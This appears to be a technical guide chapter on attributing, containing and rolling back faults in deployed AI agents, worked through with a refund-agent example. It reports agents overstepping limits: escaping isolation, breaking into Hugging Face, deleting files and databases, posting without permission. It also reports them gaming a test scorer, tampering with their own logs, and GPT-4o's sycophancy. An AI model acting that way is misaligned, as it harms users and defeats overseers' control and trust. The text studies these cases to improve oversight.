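Automated failure attribution means using software to find the agent or step responsible for a failure. In RAFFLES, a method described in a survey by Wang and colleagues, a model proposes a fault, checks it against the log and refines the proposal over several rounds. Other methods first narrow the search to a likely part of the run or a likely type of error. This makes long logs manageable, but if the method discards the part that contains the real error, it cannot find that error later.

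A method called FAMAS compares repeated runs of the same task instead. If the agent searched for orders by surname in nine of ten failed runs but only one of ten successful ones, searching by surname gets a high suspicion score. The score measures an association and does not prove that the search caused the failures. The agent may search by surname only when the order number is missing, in which case the missing number may be the real problem.

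A graph of causes connects each record to the earlier records that supplied its content. An investigator starts from the bad refund and follows the connections backwards. In the kettle run, the email and the closing message came after the payment, so the investigator can rule them out. That leaves the request, the order lookup, and the model calls before and after the lookup. The graph is least useful for the model calls, because the model reads the whole conversation each time, so in principle every earlier record is connected to every later decision. The graph can show what text the model read, but the investigator can only guess which part of it changed the model's decision.

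### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replaying the run can test such a guess. The harness restores the run to just before the suspected step, changes one thing, and lets the agent continue. DoVer, another method in the survey, does this by editing a message, an instruction or a plan and rerunning the rest of the task. For the late kettle refund, the shop could put back the old line of the instructions and see whether the agent still pays. The shop must connect the agent to a stand-in for the payment service so that the test doesn't send out real money.

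One replay is weak evidence because the agent's output varies. If the agent approves a borderline refund request 80% of the time under the new instructions and 40% under the old, a single replay with the old instructions would still have a 40% chance of approving the refund, and the engineer would then wrongly conclude that the new instructions weren't the cause. With 20 replays of each version, the expected counts are 16 approvals under the new instructions and eight under the old, a gap of nearly three standard deviations. Replaying the unchanged version is essential, because an engineer who changes something irrelevant and sees the run succeed may otherwise mistake chance for a fix.

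A replay can also differ from the original run because outside data has changed. When the shop replays the kettle run a week later, the order database shows that the customer has already had a refund, and the agent behaves differently for that reason alone. The harness can avoid this by giving the agent the results stored in the log. But a changed step may lead the agent to look up something it didn't look up in the original run, such as whether the customer has made earlier claims, and the log won't contain the result. The harness then has to query the current database or make up a result. Exact replay also becomes impossible once the provider withdraws the model version that made the mistake.

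Wang and colleagues consider replay stronger evidence than reading the log, but note that irreversible actions, outside services and cost limit its use. Replay suits Fault A well because the shop can run a few hundred stored requests against a stand-in payment service and compare the refund rates without issuing real refunds.

### How accurate automated attribution is

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test for locating the cause of a failure. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human labels for the agent responsible and the decisive wrong step. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and the strongest reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not accurate enough for practical use.

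The test itself may be part of the difficulty. Wang, Wen and colleagues ran a simple text search on all its logs and found that 26 of the 58 runs from hand-built systems ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In every case, the failure is labelled as an agent's fault. The agents may well have made mistakes before the crash, but a method that correctly reported the crash would have scored zero on these runs. An operator should check whether a run ended this way before blaming any agent.

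*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that generates a list of constraints for a task, tests every step against them and records each violation with its evidence. For the refund agent, one constraint might be that it must look up the order before issuing any refund. A language model then uses the record to identify the critical step and the type of failure. On 170 human-annotated failed runs from 11 kinds of task, the method was on average 75% better than earlier methods at locating the critical step. Because this gain is relative, it would raise the 14.2% on Who&When to about 25%, though the two sets of runs differ and the gain may not carry over.

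These scores are lower than those of Madvil and colleagues' step-by-step judge, but a long run can contain many errors, and finding any one of them is easier than finding the one that decided the outcome.

At this level of accuracy, the output is best used as a list of places to look. A person can check the kettle run without such a list but may need one for a run with hundreds of steps. Attribution within a single run would also be of little help with Fault A, which appears only when the shop compares versions.

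These methods also cannot stop a fault in progress. Wang and colleagues compare 16 methods of failure diagnosis and mark none as able to work during a run. Most need the complete log of a run that has already failed, so monitors and people have to contain the fault.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were in an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. Although they were not deployed, the case is relevant because two companies and a team of outside researchers had to use logs to work out what a very large number of agents had done.

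| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitor at OpenAI raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | A second alert follows an outage. Staff take the affected system offline and rebuild it |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet and begin using a new shared message board |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
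| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A third alert at OpenAI leads staff to stop the running tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on July 9, according to the passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The two companies probably counted different things. Hugging Face worked from the agents' logs on an outside computer, which the agents were already using on July 9, according to OpenAI.

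Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company did not yet know which model was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already told the police about the intrusion.

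Neither company could have settled the question from its own logs. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These shared identifiers connected the two investigations, much as a confirmation number connects the shop's log to the payment company's.

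Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. It wanted to analyse them with a language model, but commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company instead ran an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs within its systems. A deployer that plans to use a model this way should check beforehand that the model will accept such logs.

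### What the logs settled and what they left open

OpenAI also gave access to outside researchers. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

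The logs made the scope of the attack fairly clear. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents opened at Hugging Face was five datasets that seem to relate to the hacking test. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells.

They also pointed to a cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The same kind of comparison singles out version 27 in the shop's log. OpenAI names two other causes: the model was trained to be very persistent, and messages from other agents drew it away from its task.

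The agents' purpose is less clear, even though OpenAI and METR both had access to the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Gaps in the record add to the uncertainty. The transcripts that METR received had start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had sent them, and estimated from this that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Resets of the agents' working environments had erased part of the rest. METR doesn't know why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

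In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered the log's record of their own tool calls. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. That statement appears in a passage on training the models, so OpenAI and METR may be describing different records.

The analysis also introduced errors. The three researchers could not read more than a thousand transcripts themselves, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The model missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Because the same model had taken part in the attack, METR could not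 rule out that it was deliberately misleading them, though the researchers saw no specific case of this.

### Why OpenAI learned late

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack a week after it ended. The company had earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around May 26, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In June, the staff who investigated the first alert also found the message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. In July, their colleagues repaired the damaged system, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise that agents were communicating or why it mattered. Each time, people confirmed the alert and dealt with the immediate problem, but nobody traced it to all the affected runs.

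Even the July 19 alert, six days after the attack, was about agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems, not about the attack. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face about the disclosed attack, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI previously used models to monitor its agents' reasoning mainly in internal coding work, but has since extended this to training and testing. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

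A change to the rules for staff addresses that problem more directly. In June, the test kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

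## Stopping the agent and returning to an earlier version

A rule that tells staff to pause an agent when in doubt, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit, works only if they have a way to pause it that does less harm than the fault. Switching everything off is rarely necessary. The shop has six options for its refund agent, from mild to severe:

| Option | What the agent can still do | What it leaves half-finished |
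|---|---|---|
| Require approval for refunds | Everything else | Refunds that wait for a person |
| Remove the refund tool | Look up orders, change addresses, send emails | Conversations in which the agent has already promised a refund |
| Make access read-only | Look up orders and answer questions | Refunds paid just before the change, with no email to confirm them |
| Revoke its passwords | Talk to customers without seeing their orders | Payments sent but not yet confirmed |
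| Stop new runs | Finish the runs in progress | New requests, which go to the fallback |
| End running ones | Nothing | Runs that stop between any two steps |

Requiring approval for refunds disrupts customers little but takes a lot of staff time. Under Fault A, the agent proposes about 20 refunds an hour. Checking them at five minutes each takes 100 minutes of staff time and costs about $50 an hour. The fault costs $250 an hour, so if reviewers catch every unjustified refund, requiring approval saves money on average whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds one in five.

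Each approval should cover one refund of a stated amount. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviewed public reports of recovery features in 50 agent systems. In one report, a user of the coding agent Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" to get past a stuck installation, and the agent then ran a deletion command on the user's home folders. Of 22 reports in which people relied on approval or interruption, seven describe a full recovery and nine a failure. Most of the study's reports come only from public bug trackers, where people write when something breaks, so these counts are not failure rates.

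Removing the refund tool can create a new fault if the instructions still tell the agent to give refunds, because the agent may announce a refund that it can't issue. It is safer to leave the tool visible and have the gateway return a message to every refund request saying that a colleague will handle it.

Revoking the agent's passwords cuts off its access even when the harness no longer responds. But a payment that the payment company has already accepted will still go through, and the shop can't confirm this if it has revoked every password. The shop should therefore keep a separate password that only allows it to view payments.

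If a run takes two minutes, about 14 are in progress at any moment. Ending them immediately could leave the log with a payment request and no result. Instead, the harness can check a stop flag before each tool call. A run may still stop after issuing the refund but before sending the email, but staff will know whether each call went through and can finish the 14 requests by hand.

None of these controls should depend on the agent's cooperation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 cases of failure between people and agents. In 42 of them, someone tried to stop the agent, override it or hand the task to a person, and did not regain control. In 25 of those 42, the agent carried on with its mistake or made it worse after the user objected. A message telling the agent to stop is only more input to the model, so a reliable stop has to act on the harness, the gateway or the passwords.

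### Setting automatic cut-offs

An automatic cut-off applies one of these options without waiting for a person. In September 2025, Partnership on AI proposed three factors for deciding how much real-time control an agent needs. Stakes are how serious a failure could be, and reversibility is how easily someone can correct an action afterwards. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. A deployer has to turn these factors into limits. For the refund agent they might be:

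| Tool | Stakes | Reversibility | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | High, because it opens personal data | Nobody can take back what the agent has disclosed | Pause the run if it opens a second customer's record |
| Email | Moderate | Irreversible | Pause the run before a fourth email |
| Address change | High | Reversible until the parcel leaves | Hold the change if the account belongs to someone else |
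| Refund | High | Irreversible | Hold any refund above $100, and require approval for all refunds once they pass $3,000 in an hour |

The refund agent has four fixed tools, which limit what it can do. If the shop let it write and run its own programs, these cut-offs would not be enough, because the agent could reach the same systems in other ways.

The hourly limit protects against large faults. Refunds normally total about $1,000 an hour, so they would almost never reach the $3,000 limit by chance. If a bad instruction made 40% of runs end in a refund, the agent would pay about 167 refunds an hour, 150 of them unjustified. If the gateway continuously totals refunds over the past 60 minutes, the total would reach the limit after 13 minutes, when the shop had lost about $2,000. With only the daily cap of $36,000, the same fault starting at midnight would run for 3.6 hours and cost about $32,400.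 Fault A would not trigger either limit.

Nobody has established a general way to set such thresholds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats the choice between a warning, a pause, a rollback and a shutdown as an open research question. It suggests thresholds that become stricter as risk builds up within a session, and that are stricter for tasks that are more important or harder to reverse.

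The value of a cut-off also depends on what follows it. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) argues that developers should evaluate an alarm together with the action it triggers and the chance of success with the remaining budget. Suppose a step limit ends 100 runs a day, of which 70 would have failed and 30 succeeded. If the harness restarts all 100 and half succeed, the shop gains 20 resolved requests. If only a quarter succeed, the shop loses five, even though 70% of the alarms were correct.

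### What each hour of delay costs

When a fault does harm at a steady rate, the loss is that rate multiplied by the time needed to detect the fault, decide what to do and stop it. Fault A costs $250 an hour, and monitoring the refund count has an even chance of raising an alert within about 8.3 hours. If the alert comes then and staff need another 40 minutes to decide and act, the fault runs for about nine hours and costs about $2,250.

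More than nine-tenths of that loss occurs before the problem is detected. Halving the detection time would save about $1,040, while cutting the 40 minutes to ten would save $125. But if the alert arrives at 3 a.m. and nobody reads it until 9 a.m., the shop loses another $1,500. A cut-off that requires approval for refunds overnight would prevent much of this loss, provided that customers can wait until morning.

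The decision matters more for a larger fault. If 40% of runs ended in a refund, the loss would be $9,000 an hour, or $6,000 over the same 40 minutes. Staff should therefore have authority to apply the milder options without first finding a manager who can approve a complete shutdown.

This formula fits Fault B less well, because a wrong address does no harm until a parcel leaves. If the next van departs at 5 p.m., staff who discover the fault at noon have five hours to hold the affected parcels. If they discover it at 4:55, they should hold all parcels with recently changed addresses and check them afterwards.

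### Faults that finish before anyone can react

Some faults do their damage before anyone can decide whether to stop the agent. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. At that average rate, stopping the agent after 20 seconds would still have meant losing more than 9,000 files. An agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database and backups in nine seconds, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*.

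TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains the 48,218 deletions. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The test folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to other places on the computer. When the agent cleared the folder, it followed the junctions to the originals and deleted them. The account relies on a Reddit post that its author has since removed, so the details are uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible.

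Only prevention helps at this speed. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, object that relying on constraints alone assumes people can predict failures. That is true of narrow rules, and few people would have written one about junctions, but a broad restriction needs less foresight. If the agent had used an account with read-only access to the originals, the deletion would have failed whichever route it took.

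An incident at Meta in March 2026 developed much more slowly. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes how an employee used an agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without permission, and when an engineer followed its advice, large amounts of data became visible to employees who shouldn't have had access. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta gave the incident the second-highest severity rating. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident. Meta also said that nobody had mishandled user data.

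In this case, an earlier alert would have shortened the exposure. But switching off the agent would not have ended it, because a person had made the harmful change and someone had to restore the access settings. The agent's own log might have shown nothing more alarming than a forum post, so a monitor would have needed the data system's records to notice the problem.

### What belongs to a version

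After containing a fault, the shop can consider returning the agent to an earlier version. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and settings, and on any memory it keeps between conversations, so the shop should store each combination under one release number. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* similarly puts instructions, tools and models under change control, and recommends that each change pass a technical check and a check against current business rules.

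For Fault A, the right release to restore is the one that ran on October 2, with instructions version 26, refund tool 2.1 and the August model. It issued 407 refunds, which is a normal number. Going back to the September 30 release would also restore the old tool and the old model, so staff would have two more changes to consider if something else went wrong.

Restoring only some of the parts can produce a combination that nobody has tested. Version 26 of the instructions may tell the agent to enter a reason in a field that a newer tool no longer accepts. Old settings may bring back a higher refund limit. Hapuarachchi describes similar incomplete restores in coding agents. In one case, a "revert" command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents, and some sessions resumed from a checkpoint without their settings. In Hapuarachchi's data, only one of the 15 reports on rollback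 and one of the 27 on resuming from a checkpoint describe a full recovery.

### Releasing in stages and keeping the old version ready

In a staged release, the new version first handles a small share of requests while the old one handles the rest. Staff hold it at each share for a time, called a soak period, before increasing it. For the shop, one day at 1% would reveal a fault that sends 40% of runs to the refund tool. A week and a half at 10% would then provide 10,000 runs, which would give a better than 90% chance of detecting Fault A if the normal rate stays steady. After that, the shop could move everyone to the new version.

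The shop should assign customers to a version by their customer code, so that nobody switches versions during a conversation. It should also calculate the refund rate separately for each version, because at 10% of traffic Fault A adds only ten refunds a day, which nobody would notice in a total of about 400.

If the old version is still running, rollback only requires changing where new requests go, which can take seconds. To check that the old version still works, the shop could keep sending it 1% of requests after the new version takes over. Those 100 runs a day would reveal an expired password or a broken tool before the shop needs to roll back. They would also provide a comparison group, though one too small to detect Fault A quickly.

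A rollback also has to prevent the faulty version from coming back. On July 25, an incompatible configuration caused errors in ChatGPT and other services for 51 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers restored the earlier configuration, but a bug kept the deployment system from blocking the bad one. An hour and a half later, an automated process reinstalled it, causing another 34 minutes of errors. This was an ordinary software fault, but the shop's deployment system could reinstall version 27 of the instructions in the same way.

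Switching to an older model in the middle of a task is not always safer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a developer whose session switched automatically from Claude Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested a deletion script, but the test's cleanup step reused a variable that held the location of his home directory. He stopped the process too late to prevent the loss. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch contributed, since the stronger model might have noticed the mistake, but nobody has shown that it would have.

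### What can block the way back

If the provider has retired the old model, the shop can restore its old instructions only with a different model, which may respond to them differently. The shop should record the retirement date of every model it depends on and test a replacement before that date, even if it has no other reason to upgrade.

A changed data format can also make it hard to return to an earlier version. Suppose refund tool 2.1 stores the reason for a refund as a number, while tool 2.0 expects words. If the shop goes back to tool 2.0, the tool may fail on every refund made since the change. The usual solution is to first release a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one, and to start writing the new format in a later version. The shop can then return to the intermediate version without converting its data.

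Restoring old instructions can also restore old business rules. If version 27 introduced Fault A and shortened the return period from 45 days to 30, restoring version 26 would bring back the 45-day period, and the agent would grant refunds that the current policy doesn't allow. It would be better to keep the current policy in a separate document that every version of the instructions refers to.

Memory is the hardest part to restore. Suppose the shop's agent has a memory, and under version 27 it noted that customer C-551 qualifies for late refunds. If the shop restores only the instructions, version 26 will still read that note and may act on it. Choosing the latest snapshot is not enough either. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a snapshot can be technically consistent and still contain a document that failed validation, or a plan whose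 assumptions have expired.

Restoring the whole memory to October 2 would remove the bad note, but the agent would also forget refunds it has paid since then. If it relied on memory instead of the order record, it might pay one of them again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists five ways that returning an agent to an earlier state can go wrong, including this kind of mismatch with outside systems. Another is a checkpoint that combines parts from different times. For example, a rollback may replace a set of files with ones that nobody checked, while the agent keeps its earlier conclusion that the files are safe.

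The shop can avoid most of this by marking each memory entry with the release that wrote it and the run it came from. Staff can then remove the entries from version 27 and keep the rest. The marks also help staff find conversations that version 27 left unfinished. A person should take these over, because if version 27 promised a customer a refund, the restored version will read that promise when the customer returns.

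### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a chat model used in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company rolled back a new version of a model. The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, which contained part of the fault during the slower rollback. They began returning to the previous version on Monday, and this took about 24 hours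 because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the results of its other tests looked good. In a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old, the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

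A staged release could not have prevented this error as long as its main measure was whether users liked the model, because people often like flattery. Similarly, if the shop judged a new version by customer satisfaction, the unjustified refunds from Fault A would probably make that version look better, and a longer soak period would only strengthen that impression. At least one measure therefore has to come from someone who does not benefit, such as a reviewer who checks refunds against the policy.

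OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company has since said it will let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numerical results look good.

### Three different ways back for Claude Code

The faults in Anthropic's coding agent in spring 2026 show that a deployer may need more than one way to reverse a change. All three came from the company's own changes to the product around the model:

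| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What delayed the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make replies faster | March 4 | April 7, after 34 days | Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10, after 15 days | The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| A limit on the length of replies | April 16 | April 20, after 4 days | The original tests had shown no loss of quality |

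The company could reverse the first change simply by restoring the old default. Most users had kept the lower setting even after the company added notices about the choice, so giving them an option was not a substitute for a rollback.

The second change needed a corrected program. Anthropic had meant to clear the old reasoning once, but the program cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

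Anthropic released the new instruction together with a new model, Opus 4.7. It could remove the instruction separately, so users kept the model, which they would have lost if the only option had been to restore the entire previous release. A deployer should therefore record all the parts of a release together but be able to reverse each one separately.

The three changes also affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Separate figures for each release and setting would have made the pattern easier to find. Anthropic has since promised soak periods for any change that might make the agent less capable.

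### Conditions for restarting

Stopping an agent creates pressure to restart it, especially when staff are doing its work by hand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company decided to restore access to an internal model that works alone for long periods. OpenAI had paused the model after several unwanted actions. In one, the model was told to post results only in an internal chat, but it got out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website.

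Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the observed failures and trained the model to follow its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of the agent's actions. It then tested the safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored only limited internal access, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

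This is a sensible sequence, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI gives no counts and notes that the model may not repeat the same unwanted action in a replay. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop, but it did no damage because it timed out. Judging such a miss by its outcome, rather than by what the command could have done, makes the monitor look better.

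The shop can apply the same approach on a smaller scale. Suppose reviewers have found 60 unjustified refunds from Fault A. Staff can replay those requests with a stand-in payment service, using both version 27 and the repaired instructions. If version 27 repeats many of the bad refunds and the repaired version refuses all 60, the shop can be 95% confident that the repaired version would approve fewer than about 5% of similar requests. Staff should also test the monitor on the faulty runs to check that it now raises an alert, and replay some justified refunds to check that the agent still pays them.

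The shop should then confirm that its deployment system blocks version 27, that no bad entries remain in the agent's memory, and that a person has taken over the interrupted requests. If all three checks pass, it can restart the agent on 10% of requests.

At that share, the shop would need about a week to have a 90% chance of detecting Fault A from the refund count alone. If the fault is still there, reading 20 refunds, as the reviewer did to confirm the alert, would almost certainly reveal it on the first day. Even a sound agent may make an occasional mistake, so the shop could decide in advance to stop the agent again if it finds two unjustified refunds. With Fault A present, a sample of 20 would contain at least two about 93% of the time.

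## Undoing what the agent has already done

Restoring sound instructions prevents new errors but doesn't correct the old ones. After nine hours of Fault A, the shop has paid about 188 refunds. About 38 of them, worth roughly $2,250, broke the policy. Someone has to find those refunds and decide what to do about each one.

### Three ways to reverse an action

The shop can undo some actions, such as an address change, by restoring the earlier value. Others, such as a refund the payment company has already paid, need a compensating action. If the customer has already read an email, the shop can only apologise and send a correction.

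The options depend on how much time has passed as well as on the tool:

| Tool | Soon after the action | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Nothing to reverse, if the agent showed the order only to its owner | If someone else saw it, tell the owner and apologise |
| Address change | Restore the old address | Once the parcel has left, redirect it or send a replacement |
| Refund | Cancel it, if the shop is still holding the payment | Ask the customer to pay it back |
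| Email | Cancel it, if the shop has not sent it | Send a correction |

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns a classification like this into a check that runs before the agent acts. For each tool, a person writes down which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and at what loss. An action scores up to 1 if it can be reversed exactly, less if it can only be compensated for, and 0 if it is irreversible. A series of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the shop expected to recover half the money from mistaken refunds, a refund would score at most 0.5, and the irreversible email would bring the score of the whole kettle run down to 0.

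Kang and colleagues tested a version that blocks any action scoring below 0.80, using six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. It rose for four of the six models on airline tasks but fell for five of the six on retail tasks, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the check prevented. Still, an agent can't issue refunds if a program blocks every action that is hard to reverse. The shop would do better to use the classes to decide which actions to delay or send to a person.

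### Finding the refunds to correct

Searching the log for successful payments under version 27 of the instructions returns the 188 refunds. The estimate that 38 of them were unjustified comes from subtracting the 150 refunds that nine normal hours produce on average. That average has a standard deviation of about 12, so the true number of unjustified refunds could easily be as low as 14 or as high as 62.

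Reading all 188 runs at five minutes each would take nearly 16 hours and cost about $470. Once engineers know which line of the instructions caused the fault, they can narrow the search. Suppose the line allowed late returns. In 60 of the runs, the agent's stated reasoning mentions that line or the kettle was delivered more than 30 days earlier. Reading those takes five hours. If they include 35 of the 38 bad refunds, reading the other 128 runs would cost another $320 to find three refunds worth $180 in total.

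A person should confirm each case before the shop contacts the customer, because asking for money back from someone who was entitled to it would be a new error. The shop usually also needs the customer's agreement to take the money back. If half agree, the shop recovers about $1,100. It may reasonably decide to write off the whole amount, especially if the agent told these customers that they qualified.

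Restoring an old copy of the order database would be faster but would do far more damage. If version 27 went live at midnight and the shop restored the midnight copy at 9 a.m., it would lose the morning's orders and about 188 address changes, nearly all of them correct. It would also lose the record of the refunds, so a customer who asked again could receive a second one. Staff can still use the copy if they load it into a separate database and take only the values they need.

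### Compensating in reverse order

The usual method for undoing a series of completed steps comes from a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. They were concerned with database transactions that ran for so long that locking the data until the end would hold up everyone else. Their solution, the saga, splits the work into short transactions that take effect at once, and pairs each one with a compensating transaction. If the first k steps succeed and the next one fails, the system runs the compensations backwards:

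T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

An agent's steps should be undone in reverse order because later steps may build on earlier ones. Suppose the agent changes a parcel's delivery address from Oak Street to Elm Street and then to Ash Street. The log records Oak Street as the value before the first change and Elm Street as the value before the second. Undoing the second change first restores Elm Street and then Oak Street, which is the original address. Undoing the first change first would restore Oak Street and then Elm Street, and the parcel would go to the wrong house.

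Each compensation needs information saved before the step it undoes, which the gateway's record of the prior state already provides. The repair program can also crash. If it crashes after charging 20 of the 38 customers, it can safely restart only if each charge has its own idempotency key.

Others can see a saga's intermediate steps, so the warehouse might print a label for Elm Street before the compensation runs. A compensation can also fail, for example if the customer's card has expired. Because some steps have no compensation, it makes sense to put them last. In the kettle run, the email follows the refund, so a failed payment doesn't leave the customer with a false confirmation.

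*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes sagas for agents, with a new plan after each compensation. It also recommends testing the compensations with automatically generated cases. For the shop, one such test would issue and reverse thousands of simulated refunds and check that the accounts balance after each reversal.

### What a checkpoint restores

A coding agent may change hundreds of files in one run, and writing a compensation for each change would be impractical. A checkpoint avoids this by saving the earlier state of all the files.

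*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the conversation and tracks changed files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list that summarises what happened after each one. The system restores the files and the conversation to that point, then adds a note the agent has written about what went wrong, so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

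Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks with the model GPT-5.4, and then removed one part of the system at a time:

| What the system restored or kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
| Files, conversation and note | 87.8% |
| Conversation and note, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files and note, but not conversation | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, but no note | 51.2% |

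Rewinding the conversation but not the files was worse than not rewinding, probably because the agent then worked from a conversation that no longer matched its files. Losing the note was also worse than not rewinding.

In one task, run with a smaller model, restoring a saved copy worked better than trying to recreate the lost files. The agent had to preserve six deliberately damaged test files, but it overwrote them by running a program with the wrong setting. Without rewinding, it eventually made replacements that behaved correctly but had different contents, so it failed the task. With AgentRewind, it recovered the originals and kept its earlier repairs.

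After each attempt in these tests, a program identified the first requirement the agent had not met. Few deployed agents get such good feedback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. When Zhuang and colleagues started from 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly, AgentRewind rescued 30% of them, compared with 8% for simply continuing.

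AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder. It can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so it would do nothing for the refund agent, whose tools all act on other systems.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back the cause of a fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, which they had a model annotate. According to the annotations, restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Fault A is the second kind, because the agent would return to version 27 and continue paying unjustified refunds.

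### Why a restored agent can pay twice

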